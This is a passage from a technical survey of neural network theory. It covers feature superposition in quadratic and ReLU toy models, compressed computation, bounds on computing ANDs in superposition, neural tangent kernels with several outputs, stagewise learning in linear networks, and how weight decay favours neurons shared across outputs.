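where Wₐ lists the input weights of neuron a and b is a bias. Let wᵢ be the list of weights from feature i into all the neurons, and nᵢ = wᵢ·wᵢ its squared length. Multiplying out the squares gives xᵢ² the coefficient nᵢ and the product xᵢxⱼ the coefficient 2wᵢ·wⱼ. The target contains no products of different features, so any such product in the output is an error. Scherlis and colleagues call these errors "hallucinated correlations".

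Suppose that the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let k be the average of xᵢ⁴, known as the kurtosis. With the best choice of bias, the expected squared error is

L = (k − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The first sum covers errors in the terms that belong in the target, and the second covers the hallucinated terms. Kurtosis is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large. For a uniformly distributed feature, it is 1.8 if the feature is always active and 9 if it is active 20% of the time. Two sparse features are rarely active together, so a hallucinated product adds little error compared with a wrong coefficient on xᵢ², as the factor k − 1 reflects.

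The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

Cᵢ = nᵢ² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes j = i, so a feature orthogonal to all the others has capacity 1. Two features with the same weights, or exactly opposite ones, have capacity ½ each. The capacities add up to at most D.

The hallucinated part of the loss contains the same products wᵢ·wⱼ as the capacities. Substituting one into the other gives

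L = Σᵢ [ (k − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2nᵢ²/Cᵢ − 2nᵢ² ]

The loss now has one term per feature, and the other features affect that term only through Cᵢ, which makes the model solvable. With a scalar target, every error is an entry of one symmetric matrix, and each row of that matrix corresponds to one feature. Increasing the capacity of feature i lowers the loss at the rate 2nᵢ²/Cᵢ², regardless of the rest of the network.

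Dividing up the capacity is then a budgeting problem. If the rate were higher for one partly represented feature than for another, moving capacity between them would lower the loss, so at the optimum the rates are equal. For k above 3, this gives

Cᵢ = (k − 1)/(k − 3) · vᵢ/λ − 2/(k − 3)

where negative values become 0, values above 1 become 1, and λ is whatever number makes the capacities add up to D. Scherlis and colleagues proved that suitable weights exist for every such division. For k below 3, each additional bit of capacity is worth more than the last, so the D most important features get a full dimension each and the network ignores the rest.

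### Six features and three neurons

Take six features, three neurons and a kurtosis of 9. One feature has importance V and the other five have importance 1. If all six are partly represented, then λ = 4(5 + V)/15, and the capacity of the first feature is

C = 5V/(5 + V) − 1/3

| V | Capacity of the first feature | Capacity of each other feature |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.36 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
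| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| from 1.82 | 1 | 0.40 |

As V grows, the network goes from not representing the first feature, to representing it together with other features, to representing it in a dimension of its own. A phase diagram plots these three phases against importance and sparsity.

At V = 1, the network could give three features a neuron each and ignore the other three, for a loss of 3 × 8 = 24. Sharing lowers this to 9.6. One way to share is to let each neuron take a pair of features and compute

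0.8(x₁ + x₂)² = 0.8x₁² + 0.8x₂² + 1.6x₁x₂

The unwanted product adds 2.56 to the loss for each pair, and the missing 0.2 in each coefficient adds 0.32 for each feature. If the kurtosis is lowered to 3, both strategies have a loss of 6. Uniform features have this kurtosis when they are active 60% of the time. If they are active more often than that, sharing has the higher loss.

### One output for each feature

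Elhage and colleagues used a model that compresses the features into h = Wx and reconstructs them as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), with one output per feature. They measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature gets, using a formula equivalent to the one for capacity, so the two models can be compared directly.

Scherlis and colleagues trained both models with square, ReLU and GeLU activations (GeLU is a smooth approximation of ReLU). In their own model, they changed the activation function in the target as well as in the network. They used six features and three or five dimensions, and varied the importance of one feature and the sparsity of all six.

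The phase diagrams have the same main regions. An unimportant feature gets no capacity, and a sufficiently important one usually gets a full dimension. Features of intermediate importance share dimensions, but only when the features are sparse enough. With denser features, the capacity jumps from 0 to 1 as importance increases. This pattern held for all three activation functions in the scalar model, so the exact solution for squares is a reasonable guide to the model's ReLU version.

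In the region of sharing, the scalar model's capacities change steadily with importance, as in the table above, while the reconstruction model's capacities stay close to ½ over a large range. The region of sharing is also wider in the reconstruction model. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in that model could remain shared even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen in the scalar model, or in the reconstruction model with five dimensions.

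The capacities stick at certain values because of how the features are grouped. Scherlis and colleagues call a set of features a block if they overlap with each other but with nothing outside the set. When the network uses its dimensions fully, the capacities in each block add up to a whole number. Elhage and colleagues found many small blocks, such as pairs of opposite features that share one dimension (½ each), triangles in two dimensions (⅔ each) and pentagons in two dimensions (⅖ each). In the quadratic model, all the shared features generally form one large block. At V = 1.5, for example, one feature has a capacity of 0.82 and five have 0.44. No smaller group of these capacities adds up to a whole number, so the six features must form a single block. Three separate pairs achieve an equally low loss only in special cases such as V = 1.

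Scherlis and colleagues suggest that small blocks are useful in the reconstruction model because the weights in each block can be scaled independently. This does not help the quadratic model, since its best weights already have squared lengths proportional to the capacities. Block size also matters for interpretability, because a suitable rotation of the neurons in small blocks leaves each neuron responding to only a few features, whereas neurons in one large block mix many features under any rotation.

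### What a separate output does to interference

Two sparse features can share one hidden number with little error if they have opposite weights and each output has its own ReLU. Let the hidden number be h = x₁ − x₂, and let the outputs be ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). For the input (0.8, 0), the first output is 0.8. The second would be −0.8, but the ReLU replaces it with 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. The reconstruction fails only when both features are active, which seldom happens when they are sparse. For example, the input (0.8, 0.5) gives outputs of 0.3 and 0.

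The ReLU can remove the interference because the interference arrives at an output that should be zero. If the network added the two raw values before applying the ReLU, 0.8 and −0.8 would cancel. No later nonlinearity could recover the 0.8, because signal and interference would already be combined in one number.

Elhage and colleagues also studied their model without the final ReLU. This linear version never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. For independent features with variance 1 and equal importance, its loss is

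Σᵢ (nᵢ − 1)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

which is exactly half the loss of the quadratic model at a kurtosis of 3, the value at which sharing stops paying off. This loss also splits into one term per feature, although the model has many outputs. A single output is therefore sufficient for the convenient algebra but not necessary. The final ReLU is what breaks it.

Comparing the two models can't isolate the effect of the number of outputs, because the task also changes and the nonlinearity moves from the hidden neurons to the outputs. Giving the reconstruction model a single output would not solve this. Its target would be the sum of the features, which one linear neuron can compute perfectly, so the features would not have to compete for neurons.

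A cleaner experiment would keep the quadratic neurons, the data and the loss, and split the target among more outputs. The six squares could go into one output, into three outputs that each add up two squares, or into six outputs with one square each. The output weights would be free to vary, and each version would run with and without a ReLU on the outputs. Without the ReLU, no training is necessary for equal importances, since the losses follow from the same algebra:

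| Outputs | Each neuron squares one feature | Each neuron squares the sum of two features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 24 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 24 | 28.8 |

A neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)² is useful when there is one output, because the target contains both x₁² and x₂². With six outputs, the first output should be x₁² alone, but the neuron responds just as strongly to x₂. Every output that uses this neuron therefore gets the wrong square as well as the unwanted product x₁x₂.

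No other arrangement of three neurons gets below 24 with six outputs. Without a final nonlinearity, each output is a weighted sum of the same three activations plus a constant. By the theorem behind principal component analysis, three functions can account for at most three of six uncorrelated targets with equal variance. This holds at any sparsity and for any hidden-layer activation function. So the superposition in the quadratic model depends on its single output, or at least on having few outputs that each combine several features.

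The limit no longer applies when the outputs have a ReLU, because they are then not weighted sums of the activations. The half of the experiment with a ReLU would need training runs.

### Computing many functions with too few neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with many outputs, one for the absolute value of each input feature. One feature normally takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so the network's 40 neurons have room for 20 features. With 100 features of decreasing importance, each neuron represented one feature when the data were dense. When the data were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons.

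One arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in this network depends on the ReLU on its outputs. A neuron reads x₁ with weight 2 and x₂ with weight −½, and passes its activation to the first output with weight ½ and to the second with weight 2. If x₁ is 1, the first output correctly receives 1, but the second receives 4 by mistake. If x₂ is −1, the second output correctly receives 1, and the first receives only ¼ by mistake. Nearly all the interference is therefore on the second output. When x₁ would disturb that output, another neuron inhibits it strongly enough to make the total negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero.

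Researchers at first seemed to find the same kind of sharing in networks without a ReLU on the outputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), by Braun, Bushnaq and three colleagues, introduced a network with 50 hidden neurons that has to compute ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 sparse features. The network achieved a lower loss than one that computes 50 of them perfectly and drops the rest. The researchers called this "compressed computation" and suspected it might differ from computation in superposition, because the solution seemed to depend less on sparsity than they expected.

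Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network embeds its 100 features in a space of 1,000 dimensions along random directions that overlap slightly, and a residual connection carries the embedded input directly to the output. They showed that this is equivalent to training a plain network with one hidden layer on the target

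y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes small amounts of other features into each target. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the simple strategy on sparse data. Increasing the size of M at first lowered the loss further. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued training without it, the loss immediately returned to that of the simple strategy, so the mixing hadn't just helped training find a better solution. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions in which M has positive eigenvalues.

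The limit from the quadratic example explains why removing M removes the advantage. Without M, the 100 targets are independent and have equal variance, and the network has no nonlinearity after its output weights. If each feature is active 2% of the time, a network with 50 neurons can reduce its squared error to at most about 0.8% below that of the simple strategy. This small margin exists because the targets have a nonzero average, which several neurons together can approximate. Mixing makes the targets correlated, so one neuron can fit a direction that many outputs share. Bhagat and colleagues built weights by hand from M alone that also beat the simple strategy, but these weights did not match the trained network's loss, so part of its solution remains unexplained.

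The limit is specific to squared error. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, kept the task and replaced the squared error with the fourth power of the error. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more relative to small ones. For example, one error of 1 adds less to the loss than ten errors of 0.4 when squared (1 against 1.6), but more when raised to the fourth power (1 against 0.26).

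Under squared error, their network again computed half the features and dropped the others. When the error was raised to the fourth power instead, the network computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than the simple strategy's. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave the same kind of solution. The standard deviation of the error across features, divided by its mean, was 0.999 for squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 for every larger exponent.

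In the trained network, each feature has a code of five to seven neurons that become active together, and each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 features. To test this description, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim copied the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature's code. For every pair of features with codes of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. They also replaced the weights with a version that has three adjustable numbers: one input weight for neurons in a code, another for all other neurons, and a scale for the output weights. This version's loss was only about 1.13 times that of the trained network.

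Codes overlap, so an active feature also produces small outputs for many inactive ones. The network keeps this leakage small by making all its outputs somewhat too low. Without a ReLU on the outputs, it can't remove the leakage and can only spread and shrink the errors.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that reconstruction produces sharing under squared error, while this computation does not. It cautions against concluding that representation and computation always need different training pressures. The caution is justified, because the two tasks also differ in whether the outputs have a ReLU. The absolute-value network computes, has that ReLU, and shares neurons under squared error, so the missing ReLU is a better explanation for the lack of sharing than computation itself. Adding a ReLU to the outputs of the 100-feature network and retraining it with squared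 error would test this directly.

### How many outputs a layer can compute

Theoretical work on computation in superposition is usually about how few neurons can compute a list of logical functions, rather than which solution training tends to produce. A common building block is AND, which is 1 if two features are both 1 and 0 otherwise. For features that are either 0 or 1, one neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

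*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) constructs a layer that computes the AND of every pair of input features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, and the obvious method uses one neuron for each. In the paper's construction, each neuron takes a random subset of the features as input and becomes active if at least two of them are 1. The AND of a particular pair is estimated by averaging the neurons whose subsets contain both features. A few of these neurons may be active because of other features, but the average is close to the right answer if only a small number of features are 1 at a time.

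For a fixed error, the number of neurons grows only like a power of log m. If the input features are in superposition, this number grows roughly like √m. Errors would build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that correct them in deep circuits. The required width then rises to about m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of active features.

They contrast their construction with earlier toy models, where they say sharing requires features of declining importance. This isn't true of the quadratic model, where six equally important features each get half a dimension. Their other criticism is sound. In the quadratic model the inputs arrive separately, so only part of the computation is in superposition.

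The construction computes far more outputs than it has neurons without contradicting the limit for squared error, because it uses a different measure of success. Hänni and colleagues require every output to be within a small error ε on every permitted input, and outputs that meet this requirement can still have a squared error that is large compared with the variance of a rare output. Suppose 10 of 1,000 features are active at a time. Both features in a given pair are then active about 9 times in 100,000, so always answering 0 for their AND has an average squared error of 0.00009. A readout that is off by 0.05 on every input has an average squared error of 0.0025, about 28 times as much. But rounding the readout gives the correct answer every time, while the constant 0 misses every case in which the AND is true. Raising the exponent of the loss has an effect similar to requiring a small error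 on every input, because it gives more weight to the largest errors.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves lower bounds that depend on the number of outputs. A network that computes m′ ANDs of chosen pairs needs at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits of information in its parameters. If its layers are square and each parameter has a fixed number of bits, it needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. Adler and Shavit also constructed a network with about √m′ · log m′ neurons, so the bound is nearly tight. A layer of n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n such outputs, although it could store exponentially many features without computing anything.

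When the network makes no errors, the proof is a counting argument. Suppose one architecture can compute any function in a class of S functions, depending on its parameters. Different functions then need different parameters, so almost all of the functions need about log₂ S bits of parameters. Adler and Shavit extended the argument to networks that are wrong on a limited fraction of inputs.

For 1,000 features, the bound depends on the outputs as follows:

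| What the network returns | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| the AND of one chosen pair | 19 |
| the sum of 1,000 chosen ANDs, as one output | about 10,400 |
| 1,000 chosen ANDs, as separate outputs in a given order | about 18,900 |

Computing one AND for one output hardly constrains the network. But if a single output sums 1,000 ANDs, as the quadratic model sums squares, the parameters still have to specify which pairs to include. With separate outputs, they also have to specify which output each AND goes to. So the bound depends mainly on how many features the layer combines, and a scalar toy model can reproduce much of it if its one output combines enough features.

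Adler and Shavit mention that earlier work by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni uses fewer neurons than their own bound allows. There, only the neurons are in superposition, while every input and output has its own coordinate. The readout therefore has a separate row of weights for each output, and these rows can hold the necessary information even with few neurons. The bound on parameters still applies, but deriving the bound on neurons from it requires square layers.

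The outputs in these theorems can also be features that one hidden layer passes to the next. A network with a single final neuron can therefore have hidden layers with many outputs, and the bounds apply to those layers too. A one-layer model with one output has no such layers.

Adler and Shavit found that the best way to share neurons depends on feature influence, the number of outputs each input affects. In a network with one output, this is at most 1. When each input affects few outputs, their construction gives every output its own set of neurons, called a code, and routes both of the output's inputs there. An input that affects many outputs gets its own code instead, and the neurons shared by two inputs' codes compute their AND. They report that Adler, Alistarh and Shavit later found codes for outputs in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

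The constructions assume features that are exactly 0 or 1, and the number of neurons that Adler and Shavit's construction needs grows exponentially with the number of features active at once. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's trained network is less restricted, since its inputs are continuous and the number of active features varies. They say its codes resemble the random ones that Hänni and colleagues proposed, although the network computes ReLUs instead of ANDs.

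## What training does when many outputs share hidden neurons

The superposition results concern which solutions have the lowest loss, but training may not reach those solutions. In a network with K outputs, gradient descent adjusts one shared set of hidden neurons using the errors of all K outputs, whereas K separate single-output networks each have their own hidden neurons. Whether the shared network learns the same features as the separate ones depends on how wide the network is, how large its initial weights are, and whether training penalizes large weights.

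### Outputs that learn independently

Take half the squared error as the loss and let the steps of gradient descent be very small. Output k on input x then changes at the rate

dfₖ(x)/dt = −Σₓ′ Σₖ′ Θₖₖ′(x, x′) · (fₖ′(x′) − yₖ′(x′))

where Θₖₖ′(x, x′) = ∇fₖ(x)·∇fₖ′(x′) is the kernel of behavioural gradients from the discussion of scalar rewritings. Researchers call it the neural tangent kernel. If its entry for two different outputs is nonzero, an error in one of them also changes the other.

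Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that these cross terms vanish as the hidden layers of a fully connected network become infinitely wide. In this limit every output has the same kernel, which stays constant throughout training. A network with one hidden layer shows why. Let

fₖ(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ vₖⱼ σ(wⱼ·x)

with n neurons, activation function σ, and random initial weights of mean 0 and variance 1. Each output weight vₖⱼ affects only output k, so it contributes nothing to the cross terms. The input weights contribute

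(1/n) Σⱼ vₖⱼvₖ′ⱼ · σ′(wⱼ·x) σ′(wⱼ·x′) · (x·x′)

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. If k and k′ are the same, the squares vₖⱼ² average to 1. If they differ, the products have random signs and largely cancel, leaving a term of relative size 1/√n. This is roughly 10% for 100 neurons and 1% for 10,000. Dong and colleagues found the same kind of cancellation between hidden neurons when there are many outputs.

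In this limit, no single hidden neuron learns to respond to anything new. Because of the factor 1/√n, training changes each hidden activation by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. The hidden layers still contribute to learning, because the output changes by the sum of n of these small changes, each multiplied by a weight of size 1/√n, and gradient descent gives the products matching signs.

Under squared error, each output then follows the same equation as a scalar network. Its error splits into components along the eigenvectors of the common kernel, and each component shrinks like e^(−λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. Single-output results therefore hold for many outputs in this limit, although the "features" are only the random ones from initialization. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) analyzes a single output and calls the generalization to several "straightforward",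 which is accurate here. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, for networks with random weights and one hidden layer, training one infinitely wide network with two outputs is no different from training two networks with one output each. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that outputs with shared hidden layers stay statistically independent throughout training.

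A wide network is not enough to make the outputs train independently. With softmax cross-entropy, the error of each logit depends on all the others, so the outputs interact even if the kernel has no cross terms. The theorems also assume that the number of outputs stays fixed as the width grows. With K outputs and width n, each diagonal entry of the kernel shares its row with K − 1 cross terms, and their combined size (the root of their summed squares) is about √(K/n) times the diagonal entry. A language model has far more logits than dimensions in its final hidden state, so this ratio is well above 1.

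The scale of the output also affects how much hidden features change during training. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) divides the output by an additional factor that grows like √n, so the hidden weights have to move further to fit the data, and hidden features change even at infinite width. Its main derivation has a single output, but in a network with several, outputs that share hidden features can influence each other once those features change.

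### One summed logit in place of all the outputs

Real networks have finite widths, so their cross terms are not zero. With these terms included, the kernel for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and ten outputs has 500,000 rows and columns and takes up over 1.8 terabytes. Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, replaced it with the kernel of one scalar, the sum of the logits divided by the square root of the number of outputs. They used this kernel for every output and set the cross terms to zero, which reduced the memory to about 18 gigabytes.

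This works at initialization because the sum of K independent, normally distributed weight vectors, divided by √K, has the same distribution as any one of them. The summed logit therefore behaves like a typical single logit. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that for a fully connected ReLU network of width n, the relative error of the approximate kernel is at most on the order of 1/√n with high probability. They proved bounds of the same order for the kernel's largest eigenvalue and for kernel regression predictions.

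Mohamadi and colleagues tested the approximation on four kinds of image classifier at several widths, training each on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data. They computed the kernels on 1,000 images before training and after every 50 passes. At initialization, the cross terms were smaller in wider networks, consistent with the theorem. During training, however, the difference between the full and approximate kernels grew, both in their entries and in their largest eigenvalues. For networks of practical size, they describe the full kernel as "very far from being diagonal".

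In one architecture, an eight-layer convolutional network, the smallest eigenvalue was close to zero in the full kernel but above 0.001 in the approximation, so the relative error was very large. This also made the approximation's condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, wrong. The condition number computed from the summed logit would therefore be a misleading predictor of how easily such a network trains.

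After 50 passes, kernel regression gave almost the same predictions with either kernel, even though the kernels had become less alike. The approximate kernel usually had the higher test accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues could not explain either result, but suggested that leaving out the interactions between classes may be a useful simplification. In a test on MNIST, where a model repeatedly chose which images to have labelled next, the approximate kernel did as well as the full kernel and took about 15% as long.

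The agreement is even more surprising because the sum of the logits is an odd choice for a trained classifier. With softmax cross-entropy, the errors pₖ − yₖ add up to zero over the classes, so a gradient step doesn't change the sum of the output weight vectors, apart from any weight decay. The summed logit therefore combines the trained hidden activations using weights that are still random.

Using a single kernel for all outputs describes the start of training well, but it also misses how each output's kernel later specializes to its own target. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (2021) examines ReLU networks with one hidden layer and one output per class. Each output's kernel is the sum of a part from the output weights, which is the same for every class, and a part from the input weights, which depends on the class. The part from the input weights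 aligned with the output's own target about twice as fast as with the targets of other outputs.

### Stages of learning in a linear network

Hidden features do change during training when a network of finite width starts from small weights. The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and no activation function. It can compute only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear because the two layers of weights multiply each other. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) describes how that training proceeds.

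They assumed whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Under squared error, training then depends only on the correlation matrix, which has one row per output and one column per input. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode pairs a direction in the space of inputs with a direction in the space of outputs, and its singular value s is the strength of the connection. If the initial weights are small and lined up with the modes, each mode develops on its own. The strength u that the network has learned so far for a mode follows

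τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. While u is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, then levels off at s. The time it takes is therefore roughly proportional to 1/s.

Suppose the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, every mode starts at a strength of one millionth, and τ is 1:

| Singular value | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Excess loss once learned |
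|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.12 | 2.49 | 2.85 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.08 | 3.63 | 4.18 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 0 |

The excess loss starts at 7, which is half of 3² + 2² + 1². It falls to 2.5, stays there for a while, falls to 0.5, and then approaches zero. The network learns each mode almost completely before the next one becomes noticeable.

With one output, the correlation matrix has a single row, so it has only one nonzero singular value and training has a single stage. For the target 3x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, the singular value is √14 (about 3.74), and the three coefficients grow together in the ratio 3:2:1, reaching half their final size at time 2.02. If three outputs have the targets 3x₁, 2x₂ and x₃ instead, the coefficients are the same, but the network learns them at the three different times in the table.

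Three separate scalar networks would learn 3x₁, 2x₂ and x₃ at those same times, because these outputs have nothing in common. The result changes when outputs overlap, for example when the two targets are 2x₁ + x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂. The shared network then has a mode of strength 2.83 for the common part, 2x₁, and one of strength 1.41 for the difference, the x₂ terms. It has learned half of the common part by time 2.63 and half of the difference by 5.01. Between about 3.0 and 4.2, both outputs are close to 2x₁.

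Two scalar networks would never be in that state. Each has one mode of strength 2.24, which reaches half its final size at time 3.27, and the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ stay in the ratio 2:1 in one network and 2:−1 in the other throughout training. Sharing hidden neurons therefore speeds up learning of what the outputs have in common and delays learning of how they differ. The shared network and the two scalar networks would agree if training ran to the end, but a researcher who stopped it early would find different features in them.

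Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with simulations that started from small random weights. The task had 32 input patterns and 1,000 output features, generated by a process that branches like a family tree. The formula matched the linear network closely, and a network with a tanh activation (a smooth S-shaped function) followed similar curves. They cautioned that the match with the nonlinear network probably depends on the task.

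*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) derives a more precise version for very small initial weights. In units of time that grow with the logarithm of the inverse initial size, a mode with singular value s switches on at exactly 1/(2s). For singular values of 3, 2 and 1, the times are 0.17, 0.25 and 0.5. Between these times, the network computes the sum of the modes that are already active. That function is a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill, so researchers call this process saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

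The intermediate functions have fewer independent directions than the final one, which a count of dimensions makes precise. A linear map of rank q passes everything through q hidden numbers. With r inputs and K outputs, it needs qr weights into those numbers and qK weights out of them. Any invertible mixing of the q hidden numbers can be undone in the output weights, so q² of these parameters make no difference. The set of such maps has dimension

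qr + qK − q² = q(r + K − q)

For ten inputs, this gives:

| Outputs | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | none | none | none | none |
| 5 | 14 | 26 | 36 | 44 | 50 |

Any nonzero linear map to one output has rank 1, so training has no simpler family of maps to pass through, whereas with five outputs it can pass through four smaller families before it reaches the full 50 dimensions. The size of the hidden layer also matters with more outputs. One hidden neuron is enough to produce any linear map to a single output, but a network with two hidden neurons and five outputs can produce only maps of rank 2 or less. Saxe and colleagues show that such a network ends up with the two strongest modes and leaves out the rest.

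### One output can have several stages too

The rule of one stage per output direction holds only for linear networks with whitened inputs. With correlated inputs, even a linear network learns some coefficients of a single output faster than others, because directions with more variance produce larger gradients. A nonlinear target can also contain several features in one output.

*Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) shows this for two-layer networks with small initial weights and a scalar target y whose simplest component is quadratic. Training follows the eigenvectors of y·xxᵀ averaged over the data, with y centred. If the eigenvalues are well separated, the network stays near each saddle for a time proportional to log(d)/λ, where d is the number of inputs and λ is the eigenvalue of the next eigenvector.

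If y = 3x₁² + 2x₂² + x₃² and the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the matrix is diagonal with entries 6, 4 and 2. A network with one output can learn the three squares one after another, much as a linear network with three outputs learns three modes. With K outputs there are K such matrices, and as in the quadratic networks discussed earlier, they usually do not share a complete set of eigenvectors. The result for one output therefore does not directly give the order in which a network with several outputs learns.

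Recent theory covers some cases with vector outputs. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) approximates training that starts from small weights by alternating two steps. While the loss is on a plateau, inactive neurons turn towards the direction that would most reduce the remaining error. When one of them becomes active, the active neurons adjust together and the loss drops. The method predicts the order, timing and size of these drops, and it unifies earlier results on several kinds of two-layer network.

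*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) analyzes training from vanishingly small weights in a network with many outputs. The task is to combine a sequence of elements from a group, which is a set with a rule for composing any two members, such as the hours on a clock under addition. The network has one output per element, so every neuron has many output weights. The analysis assumes that the activation function is a polynomial whose degree equals the length of the sequence. This setup is far from a language model, but the single answer is spread over many outputs, as it is in a classifier.

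Other extensions change the network more than the outputs. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) applies the equations of Saxe and colleagues to ReLU networks by building the networks from linear modules. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) studies how a deep ReLU network leaves its first saddle, and notes that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on their equivalence to linear ones. Proving that a deeper network moves from saddle to saddle throughout training is still an open problem, according to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025). Much current work on how many examples a network needs to find a feature still uses a single output. For example, the loss in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares two real numbers.

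### Weight decay and shared neurons

Researchers often train networks with weight decay, which adds a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights. For ReLU neurons, this penalty depends on the number of outputs in a way that the unpenalized loss does not.

Doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights leaves the function unchanged. Weight decay therefore leads to the scaling with the smallest sum of squared weights, where the input and output weight vectors have equal norm. Half that sum is the neuron's penalty, and it equals ‖v‖, the norm of the output weights after the input weights are rescaled to norm 1. A neuron that feeds four outputs with a weight of 1 each after this rescaling has a penalty of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four single-output networks, each with its own copy of the neuron, have a penalty of 1 each, or 4 in total. For K outputs,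 the penalty is √K for the shared neuron and K for the separate copies.

Sharing a neuron is more efficient even if the four outputs are unrelated, as long as each can use it. The outputs all use the same feature, so this is not superposition.

Sharing lowers the penalty because the square root does not split into one term per output. If training instead fixes the input weights at random and penalizes the sum of the absolute values of the output weights, the penalty for four outputs is 4 with or without sharing. *How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) proves that joint training with such a penalty gives exactly the same functions as separate training. With weight decay on both layers, learning some outputs can help the network learn others even when it is infinitely wide, so infinite width alone does not make outputs independent.

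Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues (2023), in *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks*, developed the theory of this penalty for vector outputs. Earlier researchers had mostly studied single-output networks or treated each output separately, and separate treatment does not correspond to weight decay. Shenouda and colleagues proved that if two neurons have nearly the same input weights but feed different outputs, replacing them with one shared neuron lowers the sum of the loss and the penalty. How close the input weights must be depends on the data and the strength of the penalty. The theorem does not cover neurons that respond to clearly different things.

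One experiment tested the effect on a small problem with 50 training examples, two inputs and three outputs. A random ReLU network with five neurons supplied the targets, and the trained networks had 150 neurons. With weight decay, 5 neurons were still active at the end of training, and each fed all three outputs. With a penalty on absolute values, 85 were active and there was little sharing. With no penalty, 130 were active. Since the network that generated the targets had five neurons, sharing was the right solution here, and the experiment doesn't show how often it would be in other tasks.

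Shenouda and colleagues also compressed trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their theorem guarantees that a layer has an equally good solution in which the number of neurons is at most the rank of the layer's activations times the rank of its outputs. In the last hidden layer of a VGG-19 network, both ranks were about 10. They reduced that layer from 512 neurons to 99, and test accuracy went from 93.91% to 93.90%. In an AlexNet, they reduced the last hidden layer from 4,096 neurons to 555, and accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. These results are useful for compression but are weak evidence that outputs share neurons. For a single output, the same theorem allows about 10 neurons in the VGG-19 layer, so ten outputs that shared no neurons would also need at most about 100.

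### How an unrelated output changes a function

Adding an output can also change the functions a network learns for its existing outputs. *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) proved this for networks with one input that fit their data exactly with the smallest possible weight-decay penalty. The penalty excludes biases and a direct linear connection from input to output. Each neuron puts a kink in the outputs, and its contribution to the penalty is the Euclidean norm of the vector of slope changes at that kink, with one entry per output.

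Suppose a scalar network has to return 0, 0, 1 and 3 on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. Connecting the points with straight lines takes a kink at 1 and another at 2. The slope rises by 1 at each kink, so the weight decay penalty is 2. A function that stays at 0 until 1.5 and then rises with slope 2 also passes through all four points. Its slope rises by 2 at a single kink, so its penalty is also 2. Every mixture of the two functions has the same penalty, so weight decay does not determine which one the network learns.

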